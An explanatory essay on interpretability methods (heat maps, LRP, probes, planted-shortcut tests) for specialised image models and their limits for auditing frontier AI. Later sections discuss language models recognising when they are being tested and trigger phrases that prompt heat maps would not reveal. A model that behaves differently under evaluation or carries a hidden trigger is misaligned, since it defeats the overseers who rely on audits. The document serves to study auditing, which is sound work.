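# What interpretability of small specialised models teaches about auditing frontier AI systems

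## What an audit of a model's internals has to establish

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies which parts of an input affect a trained model's output, and what the model computes in between. It is needed because developers choose a neural network's data and training procedure, but training sets its numerical weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A network can therefore give right answers for reasons its developers never intended.

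Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and concluded that the predictions partly reflected which hospital had taken the scan. They based this on tests at other hospitals and on heat maps of a second network, trained to identify the hospital, which highlighted a metal marker that technicians place on the patient. Researchers now hope to use interpretability to examine the most capable AI systems as well. The question here is whether its record on X-ray classifiers and similar models is evidence that it can show frontier systems to be trustworthy.

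One heat map centred on a metal marker is enough to raise doubts about a model. To vouch for the model, an auditor has to support the claim that faults of a certain kind are absent, including on inputs that nobody has tried. This requires knowing how often the method misses a fault that is there, which can't be calculated from successful catches alone. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need an examination of internals, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also warn that explanations of internals are often incomplete, because researchers may find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and overlook the others.

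### Two kinds of model

A specialised model takes one kind of input and returns a small fixed set of outputs. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) studies typical examples, networks that take a chest X-ray and return a number between zero and one for each of 14 conditions. A general model, such as a large language model, takes open-ended input and performs many tasks. The most capable general models are called frontier models.

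An audit is an examination meant to support a stated claim about how a model behaves and why, for someone who must rely on that claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims and continuing evaluation of their systems and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. Examining a model's internals would be one source of evidence within such an audit.

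### A shortcut worked through in numbers

A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the right answer in the available data without being evidence for it. Correct predictions that rely on a shortcut are an example of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-rays from one hospital, 200 show a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out and shows up clearly on the image. Of those 200 patients, 160 already have a drain. So do 40 of the other 800, for instance because the lung has since re-expanded. A model that has learned to detect only drains would output "collapsed" for every scan with a drain and "clear" for the rest.

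| Patients | Number | Model's output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 160 | collapsed | 160 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 40 | clear | 0 |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 40 | collapsed | 0 |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 760 | clear | 760 |

The model is right on 920 scans, or 92%. Answering "clear" every time would score 80%, so 92% looks like real skill. But the 40 collapsed lungs it misses are exactly the untreated ones, in the patients who most need a diagnosis. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, is therefore zero. These proportions are plausible, since Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, counted drains in 80% of the collapsed lungs in a real test set.

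The usual safeguard, testing a model on scans it did not see in training, does not help here. If the same hospital supplies another 1,000 X-rays, its doctors will have treated their patients in the same way, so drains will again accompany collapsed lungs and the model will again score about 92%. A second model that examines the lung itself and errs on 8% of the scans in every group also scores 92%, but it misses about three of the 40 untreated patients instead of all of them. Overall scores on more scans from that hospital would not distinguish the two models.

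The 40 patients are still in the test set, so somebody could reveal the failure by labelling every scan for drains and scoring the four groups separately. But they would have to suspect drains first, and if drains and collapsed lungs coincided perfectly, the groups that reveal the failure would be empty. Scans from a different source, such as an emergency department where nobody has yet received a drain, would also expose the problem, because the model would output "clear" for everyone. If 200 of 1,000 patients there had collapsed lungs, the model would miss all 200, but its accuracy would fall only to 80%.

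In a toy task from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with that layout but dropped to guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all gave the right answer on the original kind of image, so no test on such images could show which of them the network used. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data.

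The obvious remedy is to test models on outside data, but for a long time few researchers did. *CheXpedition* (2020) cites a count in which only 6% of studies of diagnostic imaging algorithms included such a test. Shortcuts do not ruin every model, though, and the chest X-ray models that *CheXpedition* tested still worked on another institution's scans without further training.

### Present in the model, or relied on

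The second model in the example, which examines the lung, may still compute something about drains, because they are conspicuous and training need not force the network to discard them. An auditor might then find drains in its activations, the numbers that a network computes internally for a given input. That would show that the feature is present, but not that the model relies on it, meaning that its output depends on the feature. To test this, the auditor could digitally erase the drain from the 200 scans that show one. The drain detector would change its answer on all 200, while a model that judged by the lung would change its answer on few or none.

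*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network small enough to check the distinction by hand. The network takes three digits *i*, *j* and *k* and computes the internal values *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The last layer multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results. For the digits 3, 4 and 5, the internal values are 7, 12 and 5, and the output is 12. Anyone who inspects the first value can read off *i* + *j* on every input, but changing that value from 7 to 100 leaves the output at 12.

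In medicine, what an auditor may conclude about bias depends on the distinction. Earlier researchers froze a disease detection network, trained a new output layer on its internal features, and found that the new layer could predict a patient's race. Glocker and colleagues accept the finding but argue that success in such a test is necessary but not sufficient to show that the disease predictions use race. They compare the test to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

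The same gap appears in language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether relations such as the one between a category and its members could be read from four models, and whether changing the internal directions that carried the relation changed the predicted words. In one of the four, Qwen3 14B, the relations could often be read with reasonable accuracy, but changing the directions had only a weak effect on the output.

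The presence of information in a model's features is still a fair reason for suspicion. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found substantial information about age, race and sex in the features of models that classify disease from several types of medical image, and linked that encoding to unequal performance between groups of patients. But an auditor who finds such information has not yet shown how the model reaches its answers.

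### Four families of method and five steps

Attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output. For an image, the scores form a heat map, which for the drain detector should highlight the tube. Barez and colleagues consider attribution useful for triage and debugging, but note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the parameters of the model being explained.

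A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations. They have to choose the concept beforehand and collect labelled examples of it. A successful probe shows only that the concept is present in the activations.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need such a list of concepts. An SAE is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method is motivated partly by the tendency of single neurons to respond to several kinds of thing at once. Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, and Barez and colleagues caution that many features may have no causal role in the model.

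A causal intervention changes something inside the model to measure the effect on its output. The simplest form is ablation, which removes or zeroes a component or feature. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a variant for language models that erases a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal representation and measures the effect on the model's word predictions. The results showed that high probe accuracy for a property did not mean that the model used it.

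An audit of the drain detector would combine these methods in roughly five steps. The auditor first locates what the model responds to with a heat map, which highlights the drain. The auditor then decomposes the model's activity, hoping to isolate an internal feature that is active when a drain is in view. The third step is to test whether the model uses that feature by ablating it and checking whether the diagnoses change. A radiologist then judges whether the model should use the feature, and will say no because a drain is a sign of treatment. Finally, the auditor repairs the model and checks it again on the 40 untreated patients.

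Sharkey and colleagues describe a shorter sequence for reverse engineering, which is to decompose the network, describe its parts, and validate the descriptions. That sequence ends with a correct account of a mechanism. An auditor also has to judge whether the mechanism is acceptable and, if it isn't, show that the remedy worked.

### What differs between specialised and general models

The most visible difference is the range of inputs and outputs. The X-ray model has 14 outputs and takes one type of image, so an auditor can examine each output separately and look for shortcuts among the things that appear on X-rays. A language model accepts any text, and the behaviour an auditor is looking for may develop over a long exchange. Barez and colleagues write that most current methods for tracing a model's computation explain the choice of a single token (a word or part of a word), and they describe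 behaviour that spans many tokens as an open challenge.

X-rays usually come with a diagnosis, however imperfect, so an auditor can count the errors of a model that reads them and see which patients those errors affect. Errors are harder to count in a general model because many requests have no agreed answer. In some of the cases that worry safety researchers, the answer may be right, and the concern is why the model gave it.

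A radiologist can also say what counts as evidence for a collapsed lung. For general models, the right expert may not exist, or the model may work in a way that no expert would recognise. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network, similar to a language model, that learned to add numbers using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. Medicine has the same problem to a lesser degree. Zech and colleagues found that their network could identify the hospital with near certainty from most individual regions of a scan, so the identifying signs went well beyond a marker that a radiologist could point to.

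Outside auditors also usually have less access than academic researchers. Researchers who study a classifier typically have its weights and training data and can retrain it at will, but *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessments of frontier systems rely on public information and public products.

Even with full access to a model's internals, its size can make them hard to understand. Kimi (2026) announced that it would release the full weights of K3, a general model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so anyone with enough hardware could inspect it. The last internal layer of the X-ray networks that Glocker and colleagues studied holds 1,024 numbers per scan, few enough to plot and compare across groups of patients. By contrast, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extract millions of features from the activations of large language models.

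Finally, general models can often recognise a test, since a test conversation may seem artificial in a way that a test X-ray does not. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and in each of the three closed-source families the newest model scored highest. The benchmark measures whether models can make the distinction when asked, not whether they act on it.

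*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could read the distinction between testing and deployment from the activations of six open models, although at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of it. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because its responses so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable. Behaviour under test is weaker evidence if a model can recognise the test, which strengthens the case for examining internals. However, the activations auditors record usually come from test inputs too, which complicates the examination.

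The published cases also differ from the audits that people hope they will inform, because many of the famous ones involve research classifiers that were never used on patients or in factories. Zech and colleagues described their pneumonia task as simulated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a downloadable network that reproduced a published result. The classifiers in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), which could separate Covid-19 from pneumonia by differences between data sources, were research models too. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which studies the drain shortcut, still uses public datasets and arranges the training data so that 75% of the collapsed lungs come with a drain. In such studies the researchers choose the model and control the data, and no developer has a product to defend.

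## Heat maps on medical scans, factory parts and satellite images

Most of the well-known discoveries of faults in specialised models involve a heat map. Auditors usually start with heat maps to locate what a model responds to. People easily read too much into them because a bright patch on an image looks like an answer. The strength of the evidence from a heat map depends on how its colours are calculated and on what the researchers already suspected when they made it.

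### The arithmetic behind the colours

A classifier turns an input *x*, for instance the brightness of every pixel, into a score *f*(*x*) for an answer such as "horse". An attribution method divides that score among the pixels. The simplest one multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly:

*R*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the formula gives each pixel's exact contribution, so a pixel with value 2 and weight 3 adds 6 points. Deep networks are not weighted sums, and the gradient can mislead there because it describes only the effect of small changes. For example, a neuron might add two inputs but cap its output at 1. When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, so a slight change to either has no effect and both gradients are zero. The formula then assigns no contribution to either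 input, although the output came entirely from them.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the score itself instead of its rate of change. LRP passes the score back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron distributes the amount it has received among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

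*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ ( *z*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ ) × *R*ⱼ

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*, which typically depends on the activation of *i* and the weight of the connection. *R*ⱼ is the amount that has arrived at *j*. Because the shares at each neuron add up to one, the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to *f*(*x*).

Suppose a tiny network scores pictures for "horse" from three inputs: a text tag with value 1, the horse with value 2 and the grass with value 1. Neuron A computes 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 from the tag and the horse. Neuron B computes 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 from the horse and the grass. The score is 2A + B, or 10. Working backwards, LRP assigns 8 of the 10 points to A and 2 to B. Three quarters of A's activation came from the tag, so the tag gets 6 of A's 8 points and the horse gets 2. B's activation came equally from the horse and the grass,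 so each gets 1 point. In total, the tag gets 6 points, the horse 3 and the grass 1.

Gradient times input gives the same three numbers here, because no neuron reaches a limit and the network has no constant terms. The methods disagree about the capped neuron, where LRP splits the output of 1 into two halves, even though erasing one input would leave the output at 1. LRP divides up a score the model has already produced, but does not show what the model would do if a cue were missing. To find that out, researchers have to change the image and run the model again.

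DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used a relative of gradient times input called Expected Gradients. It compares the image with reference images *x*′ and averages the gradient along the straight path from each reference to the image:

*φ*ᵢ(*x*) = average over *x*′ and *α* of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ

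The number *α* runs from 0 to 1. With two zeros as the reference, the capped neuron's gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each input again gets one half. A map's meaning depends on the references. DeGrave and colleagues used X-rays of patients without Covid-19 as references, so their maps explain why a scan's score differs from that of an average negative scan.

### A tag in the corner of horse photographs

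PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs used in a competition to compare image classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a deep neural network and a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique for summarising the local patterns in an image. Both had excellent test scores on the collection. On a horse picture, the deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector model's map was brightest on a line of text in the lower left corner that gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the competition's organisers and participants had overlooked the tags for many years.

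The researchers then edited the images. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" answer and left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer switched from "car" to "horse". The heat map had revealed a shortcut that the test scores gave no reason to suspect. But few shortcuts are easier to recognise, because the tag was legible and separate from the animal, and seeing that it was not part of a horse took no expertise. The model was also a research classifier, so nobody depended on its answers.

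Inspecting heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the work. Their procedure computes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones, so a person only has to look at a few groups. For horses, it found four groups: maps centred on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on a tag in upright pictures, and on a tag in wide pictures.

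It also found a shortcut in the deep network, whose heat maps for horses had looked exemplary. The researchers had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the network recognised aeroplanes partly by this padding, which in aeroplane pictures mostly continued a plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected the heat maps of all 20 classes by hand.

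*Software for dataset-wide XAI* now packages the procedure as a set of tools and uses them to recreate the horse analysis. However, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) argues that pooling maps this way assumes a shortcut contributes in a similar place across images. Corner tags and edge padding meet that assumption, but a cue whose position varies between images may not.

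In another of Lapuschkin and colleagues' examples, the heat maps were informative but did not explain the network's behaviour. A network had learned to play the video game Pinball better than humans, and after long training its maps no longer highlighted the flippers. The researchers had to watch the games to find out why. The network was nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch, and never needed the flippers.

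### Chest X-rays: the outside test came first

In the two best-known medical cases, researchers tested the model on scans from another hospital before they used a heat map. Zech and colleagues measured their pneumonia detectors by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random scan with the disease above a random scan without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health scored 0.931 on new scans from those two institutions but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

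The 0.931 score was another clue, because the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733 at the individual hospitals. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of scans) than at NIH (1.2%), so a model that can tell the hospitals apart gets most comparisons between patients from different hospitals right without examining their lungs. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

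Zech and colleagues then varied the size of this incentive. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on scans from those hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on scans from those hospitals and 0.641 on scans from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset contained only 39 scans with pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the model used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

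This experiment supports the finding better than the heat maps do. The maps explain the network that identified hospitals, so they show what could identify a scan's hospital, not what the pneumonia detector used. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error. The researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images themselves, that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency scans with inverted colours.

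DeGrave and colleagues were suspicious of many published Covid-19 detectors before training any models themselves, because those detectors had learned from positive scans from one source and negative scans from another. Any difference between the sources would therefore predict the disease perfectly. They rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Models trained on it lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the rebuilt dataset, even though the Spanish X-rays all came from a single region.

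The researchers turned to heat maps only after that. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. To test the letters' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative scan. The negative scan's predicted odds of Covid-19 rose about a millionfold, and the positive scan's fell by a factor of about 280. This was one pair of scans, but of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four produced a larger rise and none produced a larger fall.

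Heat maps might expose shortcuts that an outside test cannot, because some shortcuts, as DeGrave and colleagues point out, also work at other hospitals. If Covid-19 is more common in one sex at both hospitals, a model that infers sex from the scan will score well at both. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models.

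These models were reconstructions and were never used in patient care. The systems they imitated were mostly research models too, with the possible exception of a detector called COVID-Net. According to the Allen School, several hospitals had installed it, but it was unclear whether they used it for diagnosis or only for research.

In a smaller Covid-19 project, described in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, developers saw from a heat map that their prototype relied heavily on the letter "R" beside the patient. They could think of several reasons why the letter might accompany the disease. For example, staff might place it differently when a patient lies face down, as many Covid-19 patients did. Anyone could see that the letter was not a symptom, but explaining the correlation required knowledge of how hospitals work.

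Some shortcuts on X-rays have no specific location for a heat map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can serve as shortcuts for Covid-19. A model that uses the sharpness of the lung region could produce a heat map centred on the lungs, just as a sound model would. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) criticises most analyses of heat maps for examining one image at a time and assuming that people can see the cue, when models can predict a patient's sex from scans in which people can't see what indicates it.

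Each heat map also covers only one input. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned a two-class task from pictures that contained an artificial patch as a shortcut. When the test picture had no patch, methods that analyse only the test picture could not reveal the shortcut, and finding it required a method that traces a prediction back to the training images. Heat maps that show no sign of a shortcut on ordinary inputs therefore give an auditor only weak evidence that the model hasn't learned one.

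### Models trained without labels

The classifiers described so far learned from labelled examples. Developers now often start from a foundation model, which learns from a large collection of unlabelled images to turn each image into a list of numbers called a representation. They then train a small classifier on these representations. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether a representation can already contain a shortcut, which every classifier built on it could inherit.

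A representation has no "horse" or "Covid-19" score to pass back. Kauffmann and colleagues instead explain why a model treats two images as similar. They measure similarity by multiplying the two representations number by number and adding the results, Σₖ Φₖ(*x*) × Φₖ(*x*′), where Φₖ(*x*) is the *k*-th number for image *x*. Their method, BiLRP, applies LRP to each of these numbers and combines the results:

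BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(*x*)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(*x*′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying each pixel's share in one image by each pixel's share in the other. This gives a score for each pair of places, and the researchers draw these scores as lines between the two images. Suppose one X-ray has the representation (3, 1) and another has (2, 1). Their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If LRP traces the 3 and the 2 to text stamps on the two scans, the pair of stamps accounts for 6 of the 7.

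Kauffmann and colleagues found this kind of similarity in PubMedCLIP, a publicly available medical model. They combined Covid-19 scans from an online collection with older NIH scans, much as DeGrave and colleagues had done, and trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's representation of them. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative patients, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the scans from the online collection, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the Covid-negative scans as positive. Using BiLRP, they found that the model represented pairs of positive scans as similar largely because both scans contained text.

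LRP maps of the classifier helped to explain the false alarms. NIH scans had annotations in the upper right corner, which the classifier treated as evidence against Covid-19. Covid-negative scans in the online collection lacked these annotations, so the classifier often grouped them with the Covid-19 cases. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test set contained only 25 such scans, so 40% is just ten scans. BiLRP needs no information about where a scan came from, but the discovery was not blind, because the researchers had chosen a mixture of data that earlier work had shown to be problematic. They built the Covid-19 classifier for the study, and nobody used it on patients.

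PubMedCLIP is an adaptation of CLIP, a general image model that learned to match pictures with their captions. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, published a summary, *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, that attributes PubMedCLIP's reliance on text to CLIP. Kauffmann and colleagues tested CLIP and two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, on photographs of trucks and fish. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the picture, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the truck. In the fish photographs, all three models responded to the people holding the fish. The researchers then measured accuracy on pictures where these cues no longer helped, by adding a logo to every truck picture and keeping only the fish pictures with people in them.

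| Model under the classifier | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The maps predicted the truck results well, since only CLIP lost much accuracy. They predicted the fish results less well. CLIP's maps had also centred on people, particularly their faces, yet it lost only 2.7 points, not much more than the 2.0 lost by the network trained with labels. Barlow Twins lost 7.5. The maps correctly showed what the models responded to but were a poor guide to how much it would reduce their accuracy.

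Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these habits more to the training methods than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text and faces in a picture help it do so. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise different crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre appears in most crops. Such shortcuts can arise without an accident in the data like the horse tags, so cleaning the dataset may not remove them.

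### Factory parts: the right place, the wrong grain

Factories rarely have enough pictures of defects to train a classifier, so inspection systems often learn what flawless parts look like and flag whatever differs. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a very simple detector of this kind that they call D2Neighbors. It compares a picture *x* pixel by pixel with pictures *u*ⱼ of flawless parts, and its anomaly score is approximately the smallest squared distance ‖*x* − *u*ⱼ‖². They used MVTec-AD, a public dataset with 15 product categories.

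They became suspicious because the result looked too good. This crude method reached an F1 score above 0.9 on five of the categories, including bottles, pills and toothbrushes. F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are justified, and its maximum is 1. Heat maps over the pixels were mostly reassuring because the largest contributions came from the actual defects, although the background contributed more than it should have.

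To explain the background contribution, the researchers inserted two steps. The first rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and the second turns the waves back into the same picture. The detector's output stays the same, but LRP can now assign scores to the waves as well as to the pixels. Much of the unexplained contribution came from the finest patterns, the pixel-to-pixel grain that carries no information about defects.

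Such a detector can fail when picture quality improves. Suppose an inspection system raises the alarm at a distance of 100, grain contributes 80 and a scratch adds 40. The scratched part scores 120 and gets caught. If better image processing cuts the grain to 30, the same part scores 70 and passes. Kauffmann and colleagues produced this effect by switching to a smoother method of shrinking the pictures. D2Neighbors' average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. A version of D2Neighbors that gives small differences more weight, by adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones, fell from 0.93 to 0.74. Blurring the pictures first reversed most of the loss in D2Neighbors, which supports this explanation.

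An auditor who checked only where the heat map was brightest would probably have passed the detector, since those areas were in the right place. The researchers recognised the problem because they knew enough about image processing to examine frequencies, which an auditor with a standard heat-map tool would not have done.

The "deployment" was also a simulation on a benchmark. The evidence that real factory images cause problems for detection methods is stronger than the evidence that heat maps reveal why. In *From Lab to Factory*, Hönel and Nordqvist (2025) found that most detection methods performed poorly on low-quality images of forged metal parts. They add that it can be very hard for practitioners to identify why a method underperforms.

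### Satellite images: testing the explanations themselves

There is little published evidence of shortcuts being caught in models that read satellite images. There seems to be no well-documented case of a heat map exposing a shortcut in a working land-use or crop model and someone confirming it by editing the images, as happened with the horse tag. Shortcuts are still possible, because neighbouring patches of one field look alike. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, a model can score well by recognising the place.

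In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined whether explanation methods suit satellite images. They studied five attribution methods on three satellite datasets, and ten metrics that researchers use to score explanations. Most of these tools came from work on everyday photographs, where an object stands out from a background. A satellite scene has no background, because every part of it belongs to some type of land, and one type can fill most of the picture.

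Occlusion, a method that covers part of an image and measures how far the model's certainty falls, can be unreliable. In one of Klotz and colleagues' examples, a model was 90% certain that a scene contained farmland. Covering part of the farmland with a black rectangle raised its certainty to 99%, and covering most of the image still left it at 38%. The remaining fields were enough to identify farmland, and the model's response to a black rectangle is unpredictable because nothing in the training data resembles one. Black is even less suitable for thermal images, in which a value of zero has no physical meaning.

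Grad-CAM, another popular method, has trouble with scenes that contain several objects. It weights each of the network's internal feature maps by a gradient averaged over the whole image, which merges the contributions of separate objects into a single number. Klotz and colleagues cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM located only one. They also found that LRP can assign a type of land far more or less relevance than its area would suggest.

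Scores for these explanations have weaknesses similar to those of the explanations themselves. Faithfulness metrics change parts of the image and check whether the output responds, so they share Occlusion's problem. Localisation metrics check whether the highlighted area lies on the right object, which is easy to pass when the object fills most of the scene. Klotz and colleagues found two other types of metric more stable. Robustness metrics check whether an explanation survives small changes to the input, and randomisation metrics check whether scrambling the model changes it. Both can rule out bad explanations, but a map that passes may still be wrong about the model's reasons. Klotz and colleagues also cite a review of about 200 remote-sensing publications, only 16 of which scored their explanations numerically.

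Satellite models may also be harder to audit with heat maps, which show only location, because of the features these models use. BIFOLD summarises a comparison in which models of everyday photographs relied mainly on shape, while satellite models relied more on texture. The texture of a wheat field covers the whole field, and a processing artefact in the image would too, so a heat map that colours the field evenly doesn't show which one the model used.

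### From pixels to the words of a prompt

Attribution also works on text. LRP has versions for transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that their analysis could extend to the representations such models learn, although they tested it only on images. Language models also take shortcuts, and *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists patterns in prompts among the cues they pick up.

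A heat map over a prompt can therefore show an auditor what a language model may be wrongly relying on, as it did with the horse classifier. Suppose a model reads a long loan application and answers "reject", and the map for that word is brightest on the applicant's postcode. The auditor can replace the postcode, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. A highlighted word is also usually easier to interpret than a highlighted patch of grey on an X-ray.

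The comparison is less favourable when the model writes more than one word. A 500-word answer involves at least 500 choices, each with its own map, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. The maps of the Pinball network had the same limitation, since its strategy only became clear to people who watched whole games.

Long prompts also lack the fixed layout that helped with photographs. The horse tags were always in a corner, so software could group the maps by shape, but the tenth word of one prompt does not correspond to the tenth word of another. Words affect each other, as when "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and a map with one score per word does not show which words acted together. BiLRP scores pairs of words, but a 3,000-word prompt has nine million pairs.

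A map of the prompt also can't highlight something that isn't there. If a model has learned to misbehave when a certain phrase appears, maps of prompts without the phrase will look normal, like maps of pictures without the artificial patch. Other cues are spread across the whole input, like sharpness in an X-ray. A conversation may seem artificial because of its overall style, with each word contributing a little. The map may then colour many words faintly, and an auditor could not tell from it whether the answer depended on what the user asked or on signs that the conversation was a test.

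## Planted shortcuts and how often explanation methods find them

Successes like the discovery of the horse tags can't show how often heat maps miss a shortcut, and few researchers publish maps that revealed nothing. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) add in *Feature salience* that researchers choose which images to show and which tasks to study, and that some tasks may happen to suit the method.

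Researchers can measure how often explanation methods find shortcuts by planting the shortcuts themselves. In a planted-shortcut test, they add an artefact, such as a text tag, to the training images of one class and train a model on them. They confirm that the model relies on the artefact and train a clean model for comparison. An auditor then examines both models without knowing which is which or what the artefact is. Researchers repeat this with many models and measure the share of faulty models the auditor catches (the detection rate) and the share of clean models the auditor wrongly flags (the false alarm rate). They need both rates because an auditor who flagged every model would catch every fault.

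The check on reliance is necessary because a network may not use a shortcut that is present in its training data. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained five sound classifiers on recordings in which a second sound always accompanied the target sound. Four of the models did significantly worse when the second sound was missing. The fifth was trained on recordings in which a clock accompanied every dog, but it recognised dogs about as well without the clock (a score of 0.797) as with it (0.791), so an auditor who found no shortcut in that model would be right.

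Testers can also vary how strongly a model relies on the artefact. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes adding a patch to a growing share of the dog pictures used in training, up to 95%. As the share rose, the network recognised fewer dogs without the patch and fewer ships with it. Testers could use a series of models like this to find the weakest reliance that a method can detect.

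### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

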